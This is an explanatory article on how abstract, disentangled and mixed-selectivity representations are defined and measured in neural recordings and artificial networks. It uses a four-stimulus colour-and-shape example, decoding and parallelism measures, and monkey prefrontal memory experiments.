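# Abstract and Disentangled Representations in Artificial Networks and in the Brain

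## What are abstract, disentangled and mixed representations?

A representation is a pattern of activity in a brain or an artificial neural network that carries information about something, such as the colour of an object in view. A brain area contains many thousands of neurons, and a layer of an artificial network contains hundreds or thousands of units, the counterparts of neurons. Patterns of activity can therefore carry the same information in many different ways. Researchers call a representation of colour abstract if going from red to blue changes the activity in the same way whatever else is in view, disentangled if some units respond only to colour, and mixed if single units respond to colour together with other things. These terms come from different research communities, and their meanings overlap.

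### Activity as a point in space

An experimenter records two neurons while showing each of four stimuli many times: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. If we plot one neuron's average firing rate on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, each stimulus becomes a point. Each additional neuron adds an axis, so three hundred neurons give a space with three hundred axes. We can't draw this space, but distances and angles work in it as usual. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, call it the neural state space. Its axes can also stand for the units of an artificial network. Because neurons are noisy, responses to single presentations scatter around the average, so each stimulus forms a small cloud centred on its point.

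Each of the four stimuli is a condition, meaning one combination of values of the variables under study, here colour and shape. When the shape changes while the colour stays red, red is the context. (In experiments where an animal has to work out which of two unannounced rules applies, neuroscientists also call the rule the context.) Subtracting the average activity for the red circle from the average activity for the red square gives an arrow, the coding direction of shape in the red context. The two blue items give another arrow for shape. Most measures in this field are essentially tests of whether such arrows point the same way.

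Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use these same four stimuli to define abstraction as the degree to which the two shape arrows are parallel. They connect it to the well-known observation that, in many networks, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally encode high-level concepts as directions like these, and perfectly parallel arrows satisfy its formal definition.

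The other tool is the linear readout, also called a linear decoder or, in machine learning, a linear probe. It multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. This divides the state space with a flat boundary, with one answer on each side. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, use it as a stand-in for a single downstream neuron, which can perform at least this computation.

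The test uses only flat boundaries because information can be present in a representation without being easy to extract. The retina's output, for example, already contains the identity of the object in view, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish information that is present from information in a usable format, and linear decodability is the usual test of whether the format is usable. They also distinguish usable information from information the brain uses, since an experimenter's readout may pick up information that no other part of the brain draws on.

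### A rectangle, a tetrahedron and a line

In the abstract arrangement, the four points form a rectangle, with the red items along one side and the blue items along the opposite side. The shape arrow is then the same for both colours, and the colour arrow is the same for both shapes. A linear decoder trained to tell squares from circles using only the red items will therefore sort the blue items correctly with no further training. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition on this kind of transfer: a variable is in an abstract format when it can be linearly decoded in conditions that were absent from the decoder's training. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) gives the example of berries whose shape predicts their texture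 whatever their colour. An animal that has learned the rule on red berries would benefit from applying it to the first blue one.

Each stimulus could instead have its own neuron, with one neuron firing only to the red square, another only to the red circle, and so on. The four points then form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Each stimulus is equally far from the other three, so the red square is no closer to the blue square than to the blue circle. A readout trained on all four stimuli can still report colour or shape. But the neurons that distinguish the red square from the red circle don't respond to blue items, so the two shape arrows are perpendicular. A readout trained to report shape on the red items gives the blue square and the blue circle the same score and can only guess which is which.

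If every neuron responds to colour alone, the points fall on a line, with both red items at one end and both blue items at the other, and shape is not represented. Johnston and Fusi saw a similar result in a network trained on a single task, whose activity collapsed onto the one dimension that the task required. Colour passes the transfer test perfectly here, and Bernardi and colleagues count such clustering as a form of abstraction. This is close to the everyday sense of abstracting as leaving out detail. The rectangle is more interesting because it makes colour independent of shape while preserving shape, and Chung and Abbott stress that retaining the other variables is an important feature of the abstraction in recordings and in trained networks.

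### Pure and mixed neurons

Rectangles and tetrahedra describe a population of neurons, but neuroscientists also classify individual neurons. A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to a single variable, and mixed selectivity if it responds to two or more independent ones. Tye and colleagues call the mixing linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables' separate effects, and nonlinear otherwise. The table gives made-up average firing rates, in spikes per second, for five neurons.

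| Neuron | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pure (colour) | 17 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| B: pure (shape) | 17 | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| C: linear mixed | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| D: linear mixed | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: nonlinear mixed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For neuron D, red adds 10 spikes whatever the shape, and a square adds 10 whatever the colour. For neuron E, red adds 20 spikes to the response to a square and none to the response to a circle. Both neurons fire most to the red square, so an experimenter who looked only at which stimulus each neuron responded to most would classify them as the same type.

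Neurons A and B place the four stimuli on the corners of a square whose sides run parallel to the axes. Rotating that square by 45 degrees about its centre gives the firing rates of neurons C and D, to the nearest spike. C and D each respond to a mixture of colour and shape. But the square's opposite sides are still parallel, and a readout of shape works as well as before once its weights are rotated by the same angle. So a population can be perfectly abstract even when every neuron in it is mixed. This matters because neurons that respond to a single variable are rare in much of the cortex.

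Only the nonlinear part of the mixing can make the arrows point in different directions. Yang and colleagues write the average activity for each stimulus as the sum of a constant, a colour part, a shape part and an interaction part, which has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the opposite sign for the other two stimuli. The shape arrow for red items is then twice the shape part plus twice the interaction part, while the one for blue items is twice the shape part minus twice the interaction part. Linear mixing, in any amount, leaves the interaction part at zero, so the two arrows are identical.

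Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on which variables the experimenter chose to name. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) mentions a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It is mixed with respect to those two variables, but it may be pure with respect to the value of an action. The number of dimensions that the points occupy does not depend on which variables are named. Although a linear readout performs equally well on the upright square and the tilted one, the two can differ in how much energy they use. Firing rates cannot go below zero, and Tye and colleagues note that under this constraint pure neurons use less energy. In the table, the rates of A and B could each drop by 3 spikes per second, to an average of 7, without changing the shape of the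 square. C and D average 10 and cannot be lowered in the same way, because their rates already reach zero.

### Abstract and disentangled

The word "disentangled" comes from machine learning. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, proposed that some representations hide the separate factors behind the data by entangling them, and that a learning system should pull them apart. Researchers pursued this goal mainly in generative models, networks that produce new examples of the things in their training data. If such a model represents orientation along its own direction, moving along that direction rotates the object in the picture and changes nothing else. The beta variational autoencoder, an influential design, is meant to go further and isolate each factor in a single unit.

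*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted, and offers the intuition that a change in one factor of the world should change one factor of the representation. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) still finds no agreement, but distinguishes three properties that earlier work had treated under various names: modularity (each unit captures at most one factor), compactness (one unit captures the whole of a factor) and explicitness (the representation keeps the relevant information about the factors). Neurons A and B have all three. The tilted square (neurons C and D) and the tetrahedron both keep the information but fail on modularity and compactness. The three criteria therefore rate them the same, although a readout of shape transfers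 from red to blue in the tilted square and fails completely in the tetrahedron. The neuroscientists' notion of abstraction is useful because it captures this difference.

Johnston and Fusi nonetheless treat "abstract" and "disentangled" as synonyms when they introduce their subject, and Bernardi and colleagues do much the same. Later in their paper Johnston and Fusi describe the relation more exactly. A code with one variable per unit is a special case of an abstract representation, the case in which the variables happen to line up with the axes. Abstraction survives a rotation of the points and disentanglement, in this strict sense, does not. How much the strict version matters depends on who is reading. *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) observes that alignment with the axes helps a person to interpret the units, whereas for decoding any rotation would serve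 equally well. (A similar word, "untangled", means something weaker again. Vision scientists use it for activity in which a flat boundary can separate one category of object from another, with no condition on how the other variables behave.)

### Generalization against flexibility

The rectangle has advantages, but it cannot support every task. Tye and colleagues describe a mouse that smells banana or strawberry on a companion's breath and later comes across one of the two fruits. It should eat the fruit only if the two match, so it has to use both the breath and the fruit to decide. With the coloured shapes, the equivalent task is to respond to red squares and blue circles but not to red circles or blue squares. This problem is called exclusive-or, or XOR. Each pair sits at opposite ends of one of the rectangle's diagonals, and the diagonals cross at their midpoints. If a flat boundary has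 the red square and the blue circle on one side, their midpoint is on that side too. The other pair has the same midpoint, so its points cannot both be on the other side, and no linear readout can solve the task. In the tetrahedron, the lines joining the two pairs do not meet, and a flat boundary can separate the four points in any way.

When four stimuli form a rectangle, XOR is the only even split that a linear readout cannot make. But as the number of conditions grows, the number of splits that need extra dimensions grows exponentially, and they soon form the majority. Nonlinear mixing can provide these dimensions, so that a downstream neuron can learn a new task by changing its own weights while the representation stays the same. For the full benefit, the neurons must also mix the variables in different ways, because a thousand neurons with the same nonlinear component add no more dimensions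 than one.

One drawback of nonlinear mixing is the loss of transfer, and another is the number of dimensions it can require. Ten two-valued variables make 1,024 combinations and twenty make over a million, so a population that gave each combination its own direction would soon run out of neurons. An abstract code for twenty variables needs only twenty dimensions. Kaufman and colleagues add sensitivity to noise as a drawback, because a modest change in firing rates can correspond to a very different condition. They also note that the extra space between the points representing conditions helps under some readouts.

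A representation can be partly abstract and partly mixed. Suppose we add to neurons A and B a third neuron that fires 5 spikes per second to the red square and none to the other stimuli. This moves the red square's point out of the plane of the other three. The two shape arrows now differ by about 20 degrees, close enough for a readout trained on red items to sort the blue ones. A linear readout can also solve XOR now, because the four points no longer lie in one plane. But the gap between the two XOR groups is only about 2.4 spikes per second, against 14 for colour or shape, so noise would spoil XOR first. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a surprisingly wide range of such distortions that preserve transfer and still let a linear readout make every split.

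They also found geometries of this intermediate kind both in monkeys and in small trained networks, which raises the question of whether brains and artificial networks generally arrange variables alike. Researchers can now test this in much larger systems; *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies measures devised for brain recordings to language models. If both systems have parallel arrows, that might justify some confidence that directions in a network correspond to concepts a brain also uses, or it might only show that any system develops them after learning enough related tasks. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that if all capable systems converge on the same representations, comparing models with brains may no longer reveal which ingredients make a model brain-like.

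## How are abstraction and mixing measured?

Each common measure reduces an arrangement of points to a single number, and the same arrangement can score high on one measure and low on another. The four coloured shapes are enough to show why. Let s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, let c be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and suppose that the average activity for each stimulus is

s·e₁ + c·e₂ + d·s·c·e₃

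Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the state space, and they need not line up with the axes of single neurons. The first term is the shape part of the activity, the second is the colour part, and the third is the interaction part, whose size depends on d. When d is 0 the four points form a square, and when d is 1 they form a tetrahedron. On each presentation, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction moves the activity away from its average.

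The table gives the main measures for three values of d. To keep the arithmetic simple, every readout has weights that point from the average activity of one group to that of the other, and a threshold halfway between the two.

| Measure | d = 0 (square) | d = 0.5 | d = 1 (tetrahedron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallelism score for shape | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accuracy for shape, trained and tested on red | 84% | 87% | 92% |
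| Accuracy for shape, trained on red and tested on blue | 84% | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy for XOR (red square and blue circle against the rest) | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| Average accuracy over shape, colour and XOR | 73% | 79% | 84% |
| Participation ratio of the four averages | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

As d grows, the shape readout transfers less well from red to blue items, and XOR becomes easier to read out. This trade-off between generalization and flexibility is gradual. At d = 0.5, a shape readout trained only on red items still classifies three-quarters of blue items correctly, and an XOR readout is correct more than two-thirds of the time.

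### Decoding accuracy

Decoding accuracy is the share of presentations that a linear readout classifies correctly after training on other presentations of the same conditions. In the example, the red square and the red circle are 2√(1 + d²) apart, and the readout makes a mistake when noise moves the activity more than half that distance towards the wrong side. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(√(1 + d²)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean.

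Experimenters can usually record only a few neurons at once, so real recordings need some extra steps. Bernardi and colleagues built artificial presentations of each condition by taking each neuron's spike count from a separately chosen random presentation of that condition. They set aside five presentations per condition for testing, trained a support vector machine (a linear readout that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups) on the others, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. The procedure discards any correlation between the noise of different neurons, but the recordings held little information about such correlations anyway.

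A readout can be highly accurate even when the representation is not abstract. In the table, accuracy within the red context is highest for the tetrahedron, where a readout of shape doesn't transfer at all. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar result in monkey prefrontal cortex. At one point in their task, they could decode the context with about 90% accuracy, but transfer to new conditions was at chance. Chung and Abbott point out more generally that very different geometries can be equally easy to separate with a flat boundary.

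### The parallelism score

The parallelism score (PS) is the average cosine of the angles between a variable's coding directions. In the example, the shape arrow is 2e₁ + 2d·e₃ for red items and 2e₁ − 2d·e₃ for blue items. Their dot product is 4 − 4d² and each has a squared length of 4 + 4d², so the cosine is (1 − d²)/(1 + d²). Yang and colleagues derive a more general version for parts that are perpendicular to one another, (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the variance due to the interaction part divided by the variance due to the shape part. The score falls quickly as d grows. At d = 0.5, the interaction part has only a quarter of the variance of the shape part, but the two arrows are already 53 degrees apart.

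With eight conditions, as in the monkey experiment, a variable that splits them four against four has four arrows and six angles between them. The conditions on the two sides can be paired in 24 ways. Bernardi and colleagues compute the average cosine for each pairing and report the largest, because they did not want to assume in advance that, say, the same picture in two contexts makes the right pair. Even random data tend to score above zero, since the procedure picks the best of 24.

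*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) extended the score to variables with more than two values. People in the experiment followed instructions made up of a logical rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule, each with four options, giving 64 combinations. Any two options of one rule, such as the logical rules "both" and "either", give 16 pairs of instructions that differ only in that rule, and each pair gives an arrow. Ito and colleagues average the cosines between these 16 arrows, then average the results over all the pairs of options.

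The score depends only on average activity, so it doesn't measure how far responses to single presentations scatter around the average. Noise still affects the estimate, because experimenters can't measure the averages exactly. Suppose d is 0 and an experimenter records 100 neurons for ten presentations of each stimulus. The true shape arrows have a squared length of 4, but errors in the averages add about 20 to the squared length of each estimated arrow. The errors in the two arrows are independent, so they make the arrows longer without making them more alike, and the score comes out near 4/24, or 0.17, when the true value is 1. Ito and colleagues measured blood flow across the human cortex with functional MRI and found average scores of 0.15 to 0.29 in the regions where the score was statistically significant. If noise is ignored, these scores correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees.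 The arrows are more parallel than expected by chance, but noise of this kind makes it hard to tell how parallel the underlying code is.

### Cross-condition generalization

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures transfer directly, by training a linear readout on some conditions and testing it on the others. In the example, a readout trained on red items points along the red shape arrow. Along that direction, the blue square and the blue circle are each (1 − d²)/√(1 + d²) from the threshold. The readout's accuracy on blue items is Φ of that distance, which gives the 84%, 75% and 50% in the table.

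CCGP depends on which conditions the experimenter leaves out of training. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains the measure as in the table, with training on red shapes and testing on blue ones. Bernardi and colleagues instead average over every choice of training conditions from the two sides of the split. With only four conditions, this includes training on the red square and the blue circle, which differ in both colour and shape. The readout then relies equally on both variables. Shape and colour point to opposite answers for the two held-out stimuli, the blue square and the red circle, so accuracy is 50% even when the four points form a perfect square. Averaging over all four choices gives this geometry a CCGP of 75%, although it is as abstract as possible.

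This problem shrinks as the number of conditions grows. With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues trained on three from each side and tested on the remaining two, averaging over the 16 ways of doing this. No two of the three variables that define the task (context, value and action) can then coincide on all the training conditions. They note that larger training sets typically give higher CCGPs, so CCGPs from two studies are comparable only if both held out conditions in the same way. They also point out that the animal had seen the held-out conditions many times, although the readout had not been trained on them. High CCGP means that the geometry could support generalization to a new situation, but testing whether the animal generalizes would require a separate experiment.

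### From parallel arrows to transfer

Yang and colleagues connect the two measures with a formula. If a readout's weights point along the shape arrow for red items, its error rate on blue items is approximately

Φ(−PS × L / 2σ)

where L is the length of the blue shape arrow and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in blue responses along the direction of the weights. In the worked example L is 2√(1 + d²) and σ is 1, and the formula reproduces the third row of the table. When PS is 0 the error rate is 50%, and when PS is negative the readout does worse than guessing, because the shape arrow has turned round.

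The formula separates three quantities that affect CCGP. If transfer is better in one brain area than in another, the arrows may be more parallel there, but they may also just be longer, or the neurons may be less noisy. An experimenter can't tell which from CCGP alone.

The formula also assumes that the threshold lies midway between the responses to the blue square and the blue circle, because Yang and colleagues' proof first shifts the blue responses to make this true. An ordinary readout keeps the threshold it learned on red items, so it can misclassify blue items even when the arrows are perfectly parallel. Suppose that, in the square arrangement (d = 0), changing the colour from red to blue also moves the activity by 1 unit from the square side towards the circle side. The points now form a parallelogram and PS for shape is still 1, but the threshold is in the wrong place for blue items.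 The readout classifies 98% of blue circles correctly but only 50% of blue squares, for an average of 74% instead of 84%.

Bernardi and colleagues mention this case and two others in which a high PS comes with poor transfer. In one, the test conditions lie much closer together than the training conditions, so one arrow is very short even though the arrows are parallel. In the other, the noise is larger in some directions than in others, which can tilt the weights of a trained readout away from the arrow. If the noise is equal in all directions, they expect high CCGP when the arrows for each variable are parallel and the arrows for different variables are roughly perpendicular.

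In work on language models, Kiho Park and colleagues, and later Yibo Jiang and colleagues, made the linear representation hypothesis precise. In their definition, a network represents a concept linearly if changing only that concept always moves the activity by a vector in the same cone, here the set of all positive multiples of a single vector. The moves may differ in length but not in direction. Yang and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to PS = 1. If we scale the two shape arrows to length 1, the squared distance between their tips is 2(1 − PS), so the scaled arrows are identical exactly when PS is 1. A score of −1 does not meet the condition, even though both arrows then lie on the same line, because a change from circle to square would move the activity in opposite directions for red and blue items.

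So interpretability researchers and neuroscientists arrived at the same condition separately. The neuroscientists' version has the advantage of being graded, since a PS of 0.6 fails the strict hypothesis but still shows how far the network is from satisfying it. The equivalence holds only for average activity. A concept can also satisfy the hypothesis perfectly and still transfer badly, as in the parallelogram.

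### Dichotomies and dimensions

PS and CCGP describe one variable at a time. To describe the whole arrangement, neuroscientists consider every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups, called balanced dichotomies. Four conditions have three (shape, colour and XOR), eight have 35, and sixteen have 6,435. Most don't correspond to any variable the experimenter had in mind, so testing them all guards against finding only the expected variables. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* computes accuracy, CCGP and PS from the internal activity of language models for all 35 dichotomies of a text-based task.

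Shattering dimensionality is the average decoding accuracy over all balanced dichotomies. Some researchers instead count the dichotomies that a readout can solve. In the example, a readout trained on all four stimuli decodes shape and colour with 84% accuracy whatever the value of d. Only XOR changes the average, which rises from 73% to 84%. The difference between geometries is larger with more conditions. Suppose eight conditions, one for each combination of three two-valued variables, sit at the corners of a box. A flat boundary can then make only seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies. Three of these separate opposite faces, and four separate a corner and its three neighbours from the rest.

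An average of accuracies needs some care to interpret, because accuracy above 50% does not prove that a flat boundary separates the groups. The 50% for XOR on the square assumes a threshold halfway between the two groups. A readout that can put its boundary anywhere can cut off one corner of the square and reach about 59%. With very little noise, it would approach 75%, because three of the four stimuli would be on the correct side.

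The participation ratio measures dimensionality without a readout. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which activity varies most, and the variance λ along each. The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares, (Σλ)²/Σλ². If activity varies equally along D directions and not at all along others, the ratio is D. Adding a direction with a tiny variance hardly changes the ratio, but it would raise a strict count of dimensions by one. For the four averages in the example, the variances are 1, 1 and d², so the ratio rises from 2 for the square (d = 0) to 3 for the tetrahedron (d = 1).

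The participation ratio and shattering dimensionality can lead to different conclusions about how many dimensions the activity has, as they did in the recordings of Bernardi and colleagues. If d is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the participation ratio is 2.02, so most people would call the activity two-dimensional. But a readout can solve XOR almost without error, because the noise is much smaller than the variation along the third dimension.

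Noise and small samples both distort the participation ratio. If the example's activity comes from 100 neurons and an experimenter computes the ratio from many single presentations without averaging them, noise adds a variance of 1 in each of the 100 directions. The ratio for the square is then about 98. Small samples lower the ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that under certain assumptions one over the measured ratio is approximately 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ, where P is the number of stimuli, Q the number of neurons and γ the true ratio. With 100 stimuli and 200 neurons, a population with a true ratio of 100 would have a measured ratio of about 40.

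The formula for the ratio contains averages of products of activities. The bias comes from products that use the same stimulus or neuron twice where they should use two chosen independently. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving those products out. To deal with noise, they present each stimulus twice and multiply activity from one presentation by activity from the other, so the noise cancels on average.

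Artificial networks have the same problem, even though a researcher can record every unit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) averages a language model's activity for a word or part of a word over many surrounding texts. The surrounding text acts as noise, and the amount of noise varied by a factor of 700 between copies of the model trained from different random starting points. Better models have more of this noise, so an uncorrected comparison would exaggerate their dimensionality in particular. The remedy, similar to the one for neurons, is to split the texts into two halves and use only the variation that both halves share.

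Part of the disagreement over whether brain activity is high- or low-dimensional is about definitions. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, compares activity to a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane. The sheet is two-dimensional, but the crane takes up three dimensions. Similarly, principal component analysis of several hundred grid cells in rats, which are neurons that respond to the animal's location, found about six dimensions, but within those six the activity lay on the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. The participation ratio and shattering dimensionality both concern the space that the folded sheet takes up, which is what matters for a linear readout.

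### What counts as chance

An arrangement with no structure can have a CCGP well above 50%, the accuracy of guessing between two answers, so a CCGP reliably above 50% is not enough to show abstraction. If the stimuli have random positions in the state space of 100 neurons, the cosine between two coding directions is typically about 0.1 in size, positive or negative. If the cosine is +0.1 and half the length of the arrow is ten times the noise, Yang and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84%, on new items. The perfect square in the table has the same accuracy, because its arrows are parallel but short compared with the noise. For another variable in the same random arrangement, the cosine might be −0.1 and the accuracy 16%. CCGP averages 50% over many random arrangements, but a single recording contains only one.

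Bernardi and colleagues therefore compare their measurements with two kinds of artificial data. For the first, they shuffle the condition labels of the presentations, separately for each neuron. This destroys nearly all the information about the conditions, so it shows what a readout would achieve if the neurons carried none. The second, which they call the geometric random model, keeps the information but removes the structure. They move each condition's average to a random position and rescale the positions to keep the total variance between conditions the same. They then shuffle the neurons within each condition's cloud of noise and move the cloud to the new average. Most variables in such data are easy to decode, but none is abstract except by chance.

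They generate many data sets of each kind and repeat the full analysis on each, including the search for the best pairing when they compute PS. For each measure, they use whichever model gives the wider range of chance values, which was the shuffle for decoding accuracy and PS and the geometric model for CCGP. They also warn against treating the 35 dichotomies as a random sample to test whether context stands out, because all the dichotomies divide the same eight points and so their scores are not independent.

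These models test whether a representation is more abstract than expected by chance. A third model tests whether it is perfectly abstract and only looks imperfect because of noise. This model places the eight averages at the corners of a box, with side lengths chosen to reproduce the measured CCGP for three main variables, and adds noise. If the real data have a higher shattering dimensionality than every such box, the neurons must be mixing variables nonlinearly to some extent.

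Scores far below 50% also need explaining. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports a readout trained on hippocampal activity to tell whether a participant's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The readout was correct 73% of the time when applied to the position of a prey the participant had chosen, but only 32% of the time for a prey the participant had not chosen, significantly less than shuffled data would give. The neurons evidently encoded left and right for the unchosen prey along a similar line but in the opposite direction. This fails the cone definition of linear representation, although the codes for the participant's own position and the unchosen prey's position are far from randomly related.

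### From the population to single neurons

None of the measures so far depends on which neurons encode which variables. Rotating all the points and their noise together leaves PS, CCGP, shattering dimensionality and the participation ratio unchanged, but it can change disentanglement scores. Ito and colleagues describe parallel representations as the result of applying any affine transformation (rotating, stretching, skewing or shifting) to a disentangled representation. Stretching and skewing keep parallel arrows parallel, but they can turn a rectangle into a parallelogram and so reduce CCGP.

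Rescaling each neuron's activity to the same variance, a common step in the analysis, breaks this invariance. Bernardi and colleagues did this for the recorded neurons but not for the units of their artificial networks, because they observed all of those units at the same time. Rescaling each axis separately leaves a PS of 1 unchanged but can change intermediate values, so similar scores for a brain and a network are not strictly comparable unless both were rescaled or neither was.

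Kaufman and colleagues arrange the average responses in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. Each column is a point in the state space, and all the measures above describe how these points are arranged. Measuring the mixing in single neurons requires looking at the rows instead. A row is usually summarised by splitting it into the same four parts as the population's activity: a constant, a colour effect, a shape effect and an interaction. For the neuron that fired 20 spikes per second to the red square and none to the other stimuli, all four parts are 5 spikes per second.

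Judging the population from single-neuron fits alone is risky. Bernardi and colleagues observe that the linear part often dominates the responses of individual neurons, so the nonlinear part is easy to overlook. Analyzing one neuron at a time also cannot reveal how the interactions are correlated across neurons, which determines how many dimensions the interactions add.

The rows also show whether neurons come in distinct types. If we plot each neuron's colour effect against its shape effect, a population of pure neurons gives clumps along the two axes, while a population in which every mixture is equally common gives points in all directions. Kaufman and colleagues call the first kind categorical and the second category-free. Mixed neurons can also form categories. For example, a population made up of many copies of two mixed neurons has two clumps, halfway between the axes. Knowing whether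 a population is categorical doesn't tell us whether its representation is abstract, because both kinds of population can be low- or high-dimensional, although the number of types limits the number of dimensions.

Several statistical tests can detect such clumps. The widely used Projection Angle Index of Response Similarity (PAIRS) measures the angle between each neuron's effects and those of the neurons most similar to it, then compares the typical angle with that expected from random directions. If neurons form types, the angles between nearest neighbours are smaller than expected by chance. A variant called ePAIRS accounts for some variables driving the population more strongly than others, which can make the directions look unevenly spread even without types. All these tests quickly lose power as the number of variables increases, and Kaufman and colleagues advise experimenters to calculate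 how strong a grouping must be for their test to detect it. When a test detects no types in a recording large enough to reveal them, the result is evidence only that any grouping is weak.

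## Do cortical neurons mix variables?

Neurons that respond to several variables at once are common in the cortex, especially towards the front of the brain. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the neurons in an area fall into a few functional types or almost every neuron responds to its own mixture of variables. They also disagree about whether activity gains or loses dimensions on the way from sensory areas to frontal ones.

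### A memory experiment with monkeys

The lateral prefrontal cortex contributes to planning and short-term memory. In one experiment, two monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both objects and their order. The first object was one of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. After a delay, the monkeys did one of two tasks, which alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition task, they watched another sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task, they saw three objects together and had to look at the two they remembered, in the original order. The combinations of task, first object and second object gave 24 conditions. The researchers analyzed 237 neurons.

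Many of the neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. One responded to object C when it came first, but more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

An experimenter looking for "task neurons" would normally average each neuron's responses over all the objects and keep the neurons whose averages differ between the tasks. To find out how much this method misses, the researchers added noise to each neuron's activity that made the two averages equal but preserved the differences between individual conditions. No neuron then counted as a task neuron, but a decoder could still identify the task from the whole population. Its accuracy was at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkeys saw more objects, towards the original level, which had peaked near 100%. The identities of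 the two objects could also still be decoded after the same treatment.

Two neurons are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose one fires to object C in the recognition task and to object A in the recall task, while the other fires to object C in both tasks and never to object A. On average, neither fires more in one task than in the other. But the task is recognition whenever both or neither fire, and recall whenever only one does. The two neurons together therefore always identify the task, although a linear readout of just these two can't decode it, because this is the XOR problem again. A population can hold information that no single neuron appears to carry, and the number of dimensions determines how much of it a linear readout can use.

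### Counting what a readout can do

The researchers estimated dimensionality by counting the tasks that a linear readout could perform. Each of the 24 conditions can be assigned a "yes" or a "no", which gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible assignments. They estimated how many of these the readout could learn, testing it on trials it had not trained on, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. If the readout can learn every assignment, the dimensionality is 24. (This method measures positions from zero activity rather than from the centre of the points, so a tetrahedron would count as four-dimensional instead of three-dimensional.)

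The estimated number of dimensions approached the maximum of 24 in the delay after the second object. In a simulated population of pure neurons with the same amount of noise, it stayed below eight. When effects only add up, there are at most eight dimensions: one for the overall level of activity, one for the task and three for each of the two objects. Linear mixing cannot exceed this limit either, so the additional dimensions in the recordings must come from nonlinear mixing.

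The figure of 24 depends partly on extrapolation. To see where the count levelled off, the researchers enlarged the population beyond the 237 recorded neurons. They made each new neuron by swapping the object labels of a recorded one, so that its response to object A, for example, became its response to object B. They checked that this did not create artificial dimensions. But the method assumes that the brain contains neurons with these swapped responses, and the maximum is an estimate for a larger population with similar statistics.

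High dimensionality alone does not prove that the neurons were mixing variables in diverse ways. If each neuron responded to just one of the 24 conditions, the population would also have 24 dimensions. But the recorded neurons typically responded to many conditions, and the most selective ones contributed little to the result.

This flexibility is useful to downstream neurons, and the prefrontal neurons may need it too because they also send signals to one another. Each must produce the right output at every moment of the trial, given what the monkey remembers and what it sees. This can require many more classifications than the monkey's final response does. Individual neurons might perform some of these classifications internally, through nonlinear processing in their dendrites (the branches that receive inputs). In that case their firing rates could have remained low-dimensional, but they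 did not.

The monkeys made enough mistakes in the recall task for the researchers to compare correct and error trials, using 12 conditions and 121 neurons. The dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials but significantly lower on error trials. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw. The difference in dimensionality remained when the researchers removed the linear part of each neuron's response, but disappeared when they removed the nonlinear part.

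The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* links this result, from neuroscientist Stefano Fusi's laboratory, to the flexibility that high dimensionality offers. The researchers ruled out several more mundane explanations, including differences in average firing rate and in the number of trials. But the comparison is correlational, so a lapse of attention, for example, could both disrupt the nonlinear responses and cause the mistake.

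### The costs of nonlinear mixing

Random connections and a threshold are enough to produce nonlinear mixing. Suppose each neuron in a large population receives a randomly weighted sum of two signals, one for colour (+1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for shape (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle). Each neuron's two weights form a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point in any direction. The neuron fires one spike if the sum exceeds a threshold, and otherwise stays silent.

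| Threshold | How many of the four stimuli make a neuron fire | Parallelism score for shape | Can a linear readout solve XOR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two, sharing a colour or a shape | 1 | No |
| 0.54 | One for half of the neurons, two for the other half | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | One | 0 | Yes |

Raising the threshold makes the neurons more selective, which increases flexibility but reduces transfer. An intermediate threshold gives some of both. The connections are random in all three cases, so the compromise depends on how selective the neurons are and requires no learning.

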